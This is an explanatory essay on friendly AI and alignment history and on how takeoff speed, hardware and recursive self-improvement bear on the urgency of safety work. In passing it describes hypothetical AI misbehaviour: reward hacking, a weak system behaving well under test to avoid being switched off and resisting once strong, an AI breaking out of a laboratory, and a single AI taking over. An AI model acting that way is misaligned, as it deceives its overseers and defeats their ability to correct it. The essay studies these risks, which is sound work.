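# Takeoff speed, substrate independence and recursive self-improvement: three questions that decide whether friendly AI work is urgent

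## What friendly AI work is, and the three questions about its timing

Friendly AI is an older name for artificial intelligence whose goals and behaviour are good for people, even once it is far more capable than they are. Friendly AI work is the research meant to bring that about, and most researchers now call it alignment or AI safety. Much of the dispute about it is over whether the work needs to be done now or can wait until such AI is closer. The answer depends largely on three factual questions: how fast AI will advance, what hardware human-level intelligence needs, and how far AI can speed up its own improvement.

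### Origin of the term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A year later the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document on how to design a benevolent AI. It uses "Friendly AI" for AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, from the point where the systems can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals to any level of ability beyond it. Yudkowsky thought AIs might improve far past the human level, and quickly by human standards, because they could improve themselves, add hardware, and run on transistors that switch faster than neurons.

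That expectation put two restrictions on any solution. A safeguard must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would stop working once the AI improved. Designers should also assume, as a precaution, that they cannot restrain the AI by force. They are therefore left to work on the AI's own goals.

Yudkowsky used "friendly" to mean outward behaviour that people would roughly call friendly, not a copy of human friendship instincts. He illustrated it with an imaginary planet where which side of the road to drive on is a violent political issue. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A friendly traffic-control AI would take their shared aim, find out which side is safer, and send the cars there. Its programmers would not have to tell it the right action for every situation, and ideally it would act well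 even where a programmer was wrong about the right action. Yudkowsky admitted at this point that he had not yet said what friendly behaviour consists of.

The institute, now called MIRI, later argued in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* that the problem is hard because any superintelligence would have great power to reshape the world and would pursue its goals exactly as specified, whatever its designers had hoped for. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. For example, a superintelligence designed to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) added that almost any final goal, even proving a theorem, gives a machine a reason to acquire resources, including those people depend on.

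Some readers pointed out that all of this was reasoning about machines that nobody had built. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a post on LessWrong (a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas had many followers), granted that the arguments were coherent but asked what data supported the probabilities, which was a fair question at the time.

### From friendly AI to alignment

The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because Singularity University had just acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organisations' names were easy to confuse. The institute had also passed its work on rationality to another organisation, leaving research as its only activity. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes the next two years as a period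 of mathematical work on Friendly AI with much less public outreach.

A LessWrong thread, *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*, traces the word "alignment" to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, other researchers followed, and by 2018 a newsletter and a forum had it in their names. LessWrong's *AI alignment* lists "Friendly AI" as another term for the same research problem. It also includes the much-debated estimates of how quickly an AI might become more capable as part of the field, so the study of AI's speed is not wholly separate from the study of its goals.

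The work has changed more than its name has. In 2001, Yudkowsky was designing a goal system for a machine that did not exist. Alignment researchers today mostly try to change or check the behaviour of trained models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the shift from the first version of its language model GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned and steerable. OpenAI also says that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If that is true more generally, some of the work cannot start until the models exist, which is one of the better reasons for leaving part of it until later.

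### Timeline and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some definitions are stricter, such as OpenAI's, which requires systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Two forecasters can therefore expect the same capabilities at the same times and still give dates for AGI that are years apart.

A timeline is the time from now until AGI exists. Older forecasts varied widely. According to MIRI's FAQ, the median answer in a 2005 survey of 26 writers on emerging technologies was 2085. Participants in a 2011 conference at Oxford gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. At a 2006 conference on AI, 41% of participants said machines would never reach that level.

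Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a faster takeoff means a shorter period. Its speed is separate from the timeline, which is how long it takes until AGI is built. Suppose nobody builds AGI until 2070, but the finished program then runs on millions of ordinary computers and improves itself to a level far beyond any human by the end of that year. Counted from 2026, the timeline is 44 years and the takeoff lasts less than one. Now suppose a company builds AGI in 2029, but every further step needs new chip factories and slow laboratory experiments, so AI doesn't get far beyond human level until 2055. This timeline is three years and the takeoff lasts 26. Someone who worries about having time to react during the takeoff should prefer the second case, even though AGI arrives four decades sooner.

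Muehlhauser (2012) defended two separate claims, that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it comes, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow. Timing and takeoff speed may still influence each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sorted the possibilities into a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs. He reported that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because they expected shorter timelines to make a slower takeoff more likely. A company racing to build AGI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning has a precedent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that if the software comes late, plenty of cheap computing power may already be available for it.

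### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very long run of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on decimal numbers. If 1,000 chips each carry out 10^15 operations per second for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, the training compute is 1,000 × 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^24 FLOP. Doubling either the number of chips or the number of days would double the total.

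Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers need 10^24 FLOP this year to train a model that passes a certain exam, and next year find a method that needs only 2.5 × 10^23, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP then gets the capability that would have required 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the old method.

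Researchers can use the two measures to tell whether progress came from more chips or better ideas, which isn't apparent from using the finished model alone.

### The three questions

Debates from about 2008 to 2015 often raised these questions, usually without separating them. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff and self-improvement in 2008, and their exchange fills a book. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, and remarked that a "hard takeoff", meaning a very fast one, would have to happen for the institute's work to be relevant (GiveWell, 2011). *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a sceptical post, said the case for donating to the institute depended on several requirements, and listed fast self-improvement first. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a list of 25 open questions about strategy, asked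 how hard a takeoff will be and how much slow real-world experiments will delay it.

Stated separately, the questions are these:

1. Will AI advance too fast for people and institutions to adapt?
2. Can human-level intelligence run on many kinds of hardware, and if so, is hardware what is missing?
3. Can an intelligent system apply its intelligence effectively to improving itself?

**Speed and adaptation.** Adaptation means the changes in law, institutions, defences and safety methods that people make in response to new AI capabilities. For example, if an AI is good at finding security holes in software, adaptation is keeping up if software makers and governments have their responses working while that AI is still among the strongest in use. If this happens with one capability after another, the answer is no. If much stronger systems keep arriving before the response to the last ones is in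 place, the answer is yes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicted the first pattern, with many sectors of society adjusting together to small steps in AI, though it did not rule out more abrupt change.

A takeoff is "too fast" if human institutions cannot adapt in time, so even one that lasts longer than a week can qualify. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky noted that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^17 in two years. He thought his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years, which is a short time for most legislatures. Takeoff speed affects the priority of safety work because, if institutions cannot adapt in time, people have to finish that work before the capabilities arrive.

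The question about hardware has two parts. One is substrate independence, the claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organised and so can run on different physical materials. Every kind of intellectual work that a silicon machine does as well as a person is evidence for this claim. Evidence against it would be a kind of work that stayed out of reach despite more compute, better methods and even a faithful simulation of a brain. Consciousness is irrelevant here because, as MIRI's FAQ argues, the concern is with machines that solve problems better than people do, whether or not they have minds in any fuller sense.

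The other part concerns what is holding human-level AI back. If developers keep their methods fixed, add training compute, and see capability climb towards the human level, then they lacked hardware. If capability stalls however much compute they add, then rises when somebody finds a method that the old machines could have run, they lacked an idea. Developers usually change methods and compute together, which makes it harder to tell which was missing. The answer affects the priority of friendly AI work because people can watch computing power grow and plan around it, whereas somebody could find a missing idea in any year.

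**Self-improvement.** The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The third question is whether something like this can happen. "Itself" includes successors, so an AI that helps to build the next AI counts. "Effectively" means that a little help is not enough. It would be strong evidence for yes if AI helped researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the resulting AI helped them more, and each doubling took less time than the last with the same number of researchers and chips. If AI helps but each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that the doublings come no faster, the evidence favours no.

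For a long time, the evidence suggested that AI systems could not keep improving themselves. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that attempts to build a system able to learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. But those systems were far less skilled than humans at designing AI, so their failure is weak evidence about systems that approach human skill. The question affects the priority of friendly AI work because effective self-improvement could make takeoff short, leaving little time to correct mistakes in the first human-level systems.

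These questions are empirical, but some of the evidence comes too late to use. For example, the clearest proof that AI can improve itself effectively would be a takeoff already under way.

### Why the questions look different in 2026

The people who argued about this between 2008 and 2015 had to rely mostly on analogy and first principles, because no machine did the work they were arguing about. In 2026, companies pay for AI systems that write software and carry out research tasks, including some in AI research. Researchers can time a project with and without such help, or measure how long a new law lags behind the systems it was meant to govern. The threshold in the old arguments, where the timeline ends and the takeoff begins, has also become blurred. The Decoder reported that OpenAI no longer expects AGI to arrive in one dramatic breakthrough and now describes a continuous process of small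 improvements. If OpenAI is right, nobody will be able to date that threshold exactly.

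## How timing decides whether work is needed now

### Lead time and warning time

Whether friendly AI work can wait depends on two lengths of time. The lead time, L, is the number of years from the start of the research to results that developers can use. The warning time, W, is the number of years from a widely accepted sign that AGI is near to the point after which people can no longer correct mistakes. Researchers who wait for the sign before they begin will finish L years after it, which is too late if L is longer than W.

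Suppose the research takes ten years. If the sign comes 15 years before the point of no return, researchers who waited for it finish with five years to spare and can use what people learned about AI in the meantime. If the sign comes only two years before, they finish eight years late. To finish in time, they would have had to start at least eight years before the sign, without knowing when it would come.

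Even starting today can be too late. If the sign is T years away, someone who starts now has T + W years. With L = 10 and W = 2, that is enough only if the sign is at least eight years away. If it comes in three years, they have five years in total, enough for only half of a ten-year programme. People who expect AGI very soon therefore can't justify a ten-year research plan by pointing out how short the warning will be, and need work with a shorter lead time.

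The ten years are only an assumption, and people who took the risk seriously have disagreed about the real figure. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky argued that developers must work with safety in mind from the start, and he doubted that anyone could add a safe architecture to a powerful system built without one. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do beforehand, the later in the process developers can add safety. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts, such as a vision system, that nobody fully understood. On Yudkowsky's view, safety researchers must be ready before developers choose the design, so their deadline is earlier by the time it takes to build the machine.

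Hiring more people shortens the lead time only up to a point, as Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). (An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.) Builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, and deep research may also consist of steps that have to be done in order. But Ord was least sure of this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

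### How large a chance of a short warning is enough

Nobody knows what W will be, so the decision has to rest on probabilities. Let p be the chance that W is two years, and suppose that otherwise it is 15. If the research takes ten years, waiting fails with probability p. Whether that is a good enough reason to start depends on three other quantities:

- V is the loss if advanced AI goes catastrophically wrong.
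- q is the amount by which finished safety work lowers the probability of that loss.
- C is the cost of starting early.

In this example an early start makes a difference only when the warning is short, because with 15 years of warning the people who waited also finish in time. The expected benefit of starting early is therefore p × q × V, and starting is worthwhile if

p > C / (q × V).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and the early programme costs $1 billion. If finished work lowers the probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, q × V is $100 billion, and a chance of a short warning (p) above 1% justifies starting. At p = 20%, the expected benefit is $20 billion, or 20 times the cost. If the work is ten times less effective, the threshold rises to 10%. If it is a hundred times less effective, the programme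 only breaks even when a short warning is certain. This assumes that people who start today would finish in time. If they have only an even chance, each threshold doubles.

So a person can accept that the stakes are huge and the warning may be short, and still have good reason not to fund a particular project. Similarly, GiveWell (2011) agreed that unfriendly AI threatened humanity's existence and that friendly AI would be enormously beneficial, but doubted the Singularity Institute's specific work.

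Some supporters argued from V alone, since almost any p and q will clear the threshold if the loss is large enough. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on this reasoning and held that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the institute the best charity. He had rejected the argument in 2012, and noted then that prominent people at the institute seemed to reject it too. He also suspected that the institute's arguments would raise the risk of catastrophe if people accepted them. That is a serious problem for arguments from a vast V, because if q is negative, the same V counts just as heavily against the work.

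V may be smaller than supporters assumed. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) described a simple model in which lowering existential risk has large but not overwhelming value, and asked what further assumptions would make that value vast.

Expert estimates of the risk are far from infinitesimal. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites one survey in which experts put the chance that human-level machine intelligence causes an existential catastrophe at 18% on average, and another in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Ord's figure for unaligned AI in this century was about 10%. These are opinions about how likely the loss is, and they don't measure how much a given piece of research would reduce that likelihood. The calculation is most sensitive to the size of that reduction, which is also the number people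 have the least evidence about.

### How each question changes the warning time

The warning time is the years from the sign to AGI plus the years from AGI to the point of no return. The first part can be negative if people accept the sign only after AGI exists.

A fast takeoff leaves less time for corrections after AGI. If takeoff lasts a month, there is hardly any such time, and nearly all of the warning has to come before AGI.

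A hardware bottleneck may lengthen both parts, since people can watch it ease. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), the transcript of a talk, proposes an exercise that shows how. Suppose it first costs $10,000 to run an AGI for long enough to do an hour of human intellectual work, and the price halves every 18 months. The price then takes ten years to fall to $100, about what the talk assumes for an hour of a well-trained professional's time in a rich country, and 15 years to fall to $10. For a decade, AGI would exist but cost too much to replace most workers. The talk forecast a faster decline, with the price falling tenfold a year or more for a couple of years. At tenfold a year, the drop from $10,000 to $10 takes three years.

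None of this helps if AI still lacks a necessary idea. If human-level intelligence cannot run on chips, the kind of AGI that most friendly AI work addresses will not arrive, and the warning time does not matter.

Effective self-improvement shortens the second part of the warning, and can also shorten the first part if AI speeds up research before it reaches human level. The lead time may also shrink, because AI systems can do alignment research. Whether work is needed now therefore depends on whether the lead time L or the warning W shrinks faster.

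A fast takeoff and self-improvement can each occur without the other. A hardware overhang, in which far more computing power exists than the right software would need, could cause a fast takeoff without self-improvement. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed two more cases in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and the emails that followed it. Karnofsky pointed out that once people knew how to make computers do arithmetic, computers surpassed them practically overnight by carrying out procedures that people already understood. He thought the same could happen with predicting the consequences of actions. Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the Singularity Institute, suggested that scientists whose minds had been copied onto computers might use their new abilities to build an AGI very quickly.

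Self-improvement does not always lead to a fast takeoff. Tallinn mentioned that programmers use compilers, which turn code into instructions a machine can run, to compile the compilers themselves. They have done this for decades without setting off an explosion in capability. Karnofsky gave a reason why even a far more capable system might improve slowly. Evolution took millions of years of trial and error to produce the human ability to predict, and a machine might need long experiments of its own to do better.

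The main combinations are these:

| Takeoff | Mainly missing before AGI | Effective self-improvement | Warning time | What follows for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | An idea | Yes | Shortest | Researchers must finish nearly all of it before any clear sign |
| Fast | An idea | No | Short, if spare hardware lets capability jump | Researchers must finish most of it early, though the jump ends when spare hardware runs out |
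| Fast | Hardware | Yes | Some years of visible approach, then very little time | Researchers can plan by chip trends but must finish before AGI |
| Slow | An idea | No | Little notice before AGI, but years after it | Work with a short lead time can wait; work with a long one cannot |
| Slow | Hardware | Yes | Long, unless the hardware limit eases | Some work can wait for better systems, if people watch for acceleration |
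| Slow | Hardware | No | Longest | Waiting costs least, and building up the field matters more than early results |

### The case for waiting

Karnofsky told Tallinn that the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected people working with computers to surpass unaided humans in any field before a computer did so alone, and he saw no reason why the study of intelligence should be an exception. He concluded that people would have much better tools for thinking about AGI before they had AGI, and that those tools would make the early work "moot". For example, he imagined an AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and that would quickly surpass everything the institute had written.

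When Karnofsky called AGI "far", he meant that many revolutionary narrow tools would come first, so this argument doesn't depend on AGI being many years away. When Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10% or more, Karnofsky replied that the estimate did not sound unreasonable.

Tallinn answered that he put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease who would rather try an imperfect cure than do nothing. He added that Karnofsky could not simply assume that the better tools would turn up, any more than one could assume that an asteroid would strike that afternoon. Karnofsky compared their situation to facing a bomb when none of them knew anything about bombs and a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He thought that people who know that little don't help by thinking up suggestions for the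 squad, and that they should put their energy into something else. Amodei, who was also on the call, wondered whether the idea of defusing a bomb was itself mistaken.

Much of their disagreement was about which of them relied on a long chain of assumptions. In Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky was nearly certain that the first AGI would only give advice, would have no side effects, and would not help anyone build a more dangerous AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his view, and that it was the institute's work that depended on many questionable assumptions all being true. Neither changed the other's mind much. Even if Tallinn's double-digit estimate of the risk is well founded, it does not answer an objection about whether work done in 2011 would reduce that risk.

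Karnofsky (2012) developed the objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He distinguished an AI "agent", which works out the best action and carries it out, from a "tool", which shows the best action to a person instead. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky expected AGI to work this way by default, because almost all software did. He thought a tool-AGI could then help people think through the friendliness problem so well that earlier theory would be worthless.

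Karnofsky's second reason to distrust theory written in advance was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people checked a formal argument that an AGI was friendly and found no fault in it, he put the chance of a catastrophic result above 90%. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, reviewed a draft and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing.

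Companies now sell AI systems that run programs and carry out tasks for their users, so it was a mistake to count on AGI remaining a tool by default. The expectation that AI would help with research before AGI arrived has held up much better. Karnofsky's priorities also changed. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he led, which grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and raised its giving considerably from about then.

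Ord's case for waiting rests on what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer might then learn that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. In the calculation above, a tenfold cut in q raises the necessary chance of a short warning from 1% to 10%, which would change some people's decision but not others'.

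Ord's discount depended on the forecasts he had. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers, so he expected to wait 25 to 35 years before most of the risk occurred. Twelve of those years have passed, so even someone who still believes those forecasts should now apply a smaller discount than he did.

### Replies to the case for waiting

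Sceptics sometimes compare early safety work to asking Alan Turing in 1945 how to stop computer hacking, when he might have suggested only locking up the punch cards. Supporters reply that early researchers can look for problems that affect whole classes of system without having to write the code that will control a future machine. For example, any program that learns from a reward signal might find a way to raise the signal without doing its job. People with electrodes in the brain's reward centres have behaved similarly, pressing a button to stimulate them thousands of times an hour and losing interest in nearly everything else.

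Researchers could describe that problem without knowing how future AI would work, and they now study it in trained models as reward hacking. Yudkowsky's 2001 designs have been far less relevant to those models. So early work can stay useful, but it isn't easy to tell beforehand which parts will.

Supporters of an early start also doubt that people can build AI first and then fix it through testing. A weak system with bad goals may have reason to behave well, since its owners could otherwise switch it off. If it later becomes strong enough to resist them, that reason disappears, and its good behaviour in earlier tests won't show what it will do next. This conflicts with Karnofsky's point about feedback, which rested on his distrust of untested theory. If untested theory and tests of weak systems are both unreliable guides to strong systems, the problem is harder than either argument suggests,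 and the lead time is probably longer.

#### Will there be a clear sign?

The definition of warning time assumes that a widely accepted sign will come. Yudkowsky denied this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

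Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no clear warning that AGI was near until AGI itself was running. Experts have misjudged how close a technology was even while building it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he was in charge of the first one. Yudkowsky argued that a technology feels much the same to someone who doesn't know how to build it, whether it is 50 years away or two. Progress depends on the people who know most, but everyone else judges the difficulty by their own knowledge.

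Past milestones give him some support. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since reached all of these milestones, but most people did not take them as that sign. The paper distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which would show that AI is dangerous but not necessarily that AGI is close.

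If Yudkowsky is right, the first part of W is zero or less, and people who wait for agreement have only the time between AGI and the point of no return, which could be years in a slow takeoff and almost nothing in a fast one. But Wright and Fermi are two cases chosen because the experts were too pessimistic, and AI researchers have a history of being too optimistic. Those who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, hoped to make significant progress on machine use of language in one summer. People also often act on disputed evidence, so even without an undeniable sign they could make a plan with a definite trigger, such as starting a certain project when AI passes a certain test. Yudkowsky complained that people who said "later" had no such plan. He advised anyone who meant to start later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they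 could for aligning an AGI built with current technology, and to publish it even if it wasn't good enough.

#### Work that is worth more when done early

Ord named several kinds of work that are more valuable when started early because they affect everything that comes afterwards. One is setting a field's course, since a movement that trains the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out early. Another is training people and strengthening organisations, because starting early leaves more years to use the improvement. A third is growing the movement. Ord thought an extra hour spent on this early on could well produce 100 hours of work later, although growing too fast might dilute the movement's values or make it collapse.

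For the same reason, he thought some early technical research was worth doing. It can show whether a risk is credible and give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. He valued it for these effects and expected most of the direct results to come from later work. On this view, the first papers on friendly AI could have been worth writing even if they were useless as engineering.

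After writing the essay, Ord added a stronger reason for early research, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AGI comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on its safety, so each additional person matters more. If ten researchers work on the problem and AGI arrives in five years, they will have put in 50 researcher-years, and one more would add 2%. If AGI arrives after a large field has put in 5,000 researcher-years, one more would add 0.02%. Some early work is therefore a sensible hedge even for people who think AGI is probably far off, and Ord accepted that the effect could be large.

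### What the three questions leave out

The answers to the three questions mainly affect W. The difficulty of alignment is a separate question, and it affects both the lead time and the value of finishing. If making an AGI safe takes six months of ordinary engineering, two years of warning is plenty. If nobody can do it, q is zero and no amount of warning helps, although people might then have reason to delay AGI or not to build it. An early start matters most when the problem would take years to solve but is still solvable.

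Researchers can also solve a problem without making anyone safer. Karnofsky pointed out that a developer reckless enough to release a dangerous AGI in a race for power would be unlikely to slow down for friendliness theory. Yudkowsky, in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published, did not expect to be able to hand an AGI project a set of results 30 years later and make its AI safe. Both remarks suggest that part of the work is persuading developers to want the results, or getting governments to require them.

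Friendly AI work competes with other work for people and money. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* gives an extreme case, in which AI is 500 years away and either nanotechnology or the simulation of whole human brains is 20 years away. Anyone who believed that would have more important work to do than AI safety, even if AI eventually arrived with little warning.

Even if somebody should do the work now, whether one more person should join also depends on how many people are already doing it. A new researcher in 2001 could double the effort on some questions, whereas a newcomer to a large field may do work that others would have done within the year.

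## What takeoff speed means, and how fast AI is advancing

### Three measures of takeoff speed

People who argue about whether takeoff will be slow or fast often measure its speed differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by the calendar time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

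Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, preferred to measure takeoff speed by economic growth. In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above the 3% that Christiano took as normal. He thought AI would change the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because systems short of superintelligence would already have large effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that this was sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Counting from today, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later than people who expect a fast one do.

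Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from a point before AI reaches human level. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. Because the definition depends on what AI could do, slow adoption by firms doesn't make the takeoff longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his forecast as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

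These measures can give different results for the same events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2040, and becomes superintelligent six months later. Until the late 2030s, law and habit keep most firms from using it. Output that doesn't depend on AI stays at 100 units a year. AI-driven output is 1 unit in 2037 and quadruples each year after that. Total output from 2037 to 2041 is 101, 104, 116, 164 and 356 units.

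| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: from human level to superintelligence | Six months | Moderate |
| Christiano: a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | Output grows by 64% in the four years to 2040, then more than doubles in one year | Fast |
| Davidson: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Ten years | More than three times as long as his forecast |

If firms had adopted the same AI earlier, and output had grown by 20% a year from 2034 to 2038, it would have doubled in those four years. Christiano's test would then have classed the takeoff as slow, even though the technology was the same. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a similar point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Even if AI improves gradually, it may have no major effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. World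 output therefore partly measures how readily firms adopt AI and regulators allow it.

In this example, safety researchers would have Davidson's ten years as warning before AGI, if people notice, and Bostrom's six months to correct mistakes afterwards. They need both numbers to work out the warning time.

### Speed, continuity and locality

Speed is separate from continuity, which is whether capability rises without jumps. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a framework in which capability rises continuously as developers add training compute and improve their algorithms, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. Astral Codex Ten compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A jump could also be followed by a slow takeoff. For example, a new method might lift AI from a child's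 level to an adult's overnight, and then thirty years might pass before anyone improved on it much. Davidson's framework assumes continuity, so his forecast is not evidence against jumps.

A takeoff is local if one project gets far ahead of all the others. A takeoff could be fast everywhere at once, with dozens of companies a few weeks apart, or slow and confined to one secret laboratory. People who fear that a single AI will take over usually expect a takeoff that is both local and fast.

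### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. Suppose 100 researchers raise a system's score by five points a year. If the next points are no harder to gain, 200 researchers will raise it by ten points a year, but if they are twice as hard, the larger team will still gain only five.

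A takeoff can thus be fast because improvements are easy, because a great deal of effort goes into them, or both. The AI may supply some of that effort once it can do research. One reader's comment on *Superintelligence 6* called Bostrom's case for a faster takeoff weak. The main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were that an AI might have spare hardware or a large body of existing text to draw on. The reader thought people had probably used up both already, and that each could give only a one-off boost. Fast-improving hardware helps every software project, so it doesn't set AI apart. The argument therefore depends on a huge increase in optimisation power.

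I find no accepted unit for either quantity in this literature, and without one the equation cannot produce a forecast.

 

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project pulls ahead

The 2008 debate, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was largely about locality, meaning whether one small group could gain a large lead over everyone else. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked why a small team of AIs that did this should be any more believable.

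The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought even seeing modern software would not have saved them, because useful tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

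Hanson also looked at the three events he thought had most changed the growth rate of the world economy: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The places that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed trading partners and others could imitate them. Hanson attributed the first movers' shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected the next such change to be widely shared too.

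Yudkowsky replied that AI projects passed very little on to each other. In 2008 their programmers mostly wrote their own code and used almost nothing that other AI programs had learned. He compared the projects to species, which exchange genes only among their own members. If two programs store knowledge in different forms, an improvement to one is hard to transfer to the other. The gains therefore stay in the improved program and make its next gains easier. Humans would benefit least, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain.

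When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, much of their disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the many things a mind knows and the routines it has learned. He said a better-planned New York in the desert would attract few people, because a city works well when full of people doing many specific things. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture. He argued that humans have only about 30,000 genes for the whole body, which leaves little room for a complicated brain design. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality.

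Modern AI has turned out closer to Hanson's view on both points than Yudkowsky expected. Models get much of their ability from enormous amounts of human writing, and some developers publish trained models that others can download and build on. But in all of Hanson's historical cases, people were copying other people. An AI that did its own research could keep its improvements secret and run many copies of itself, and we can't infer from those cases how far it would get.

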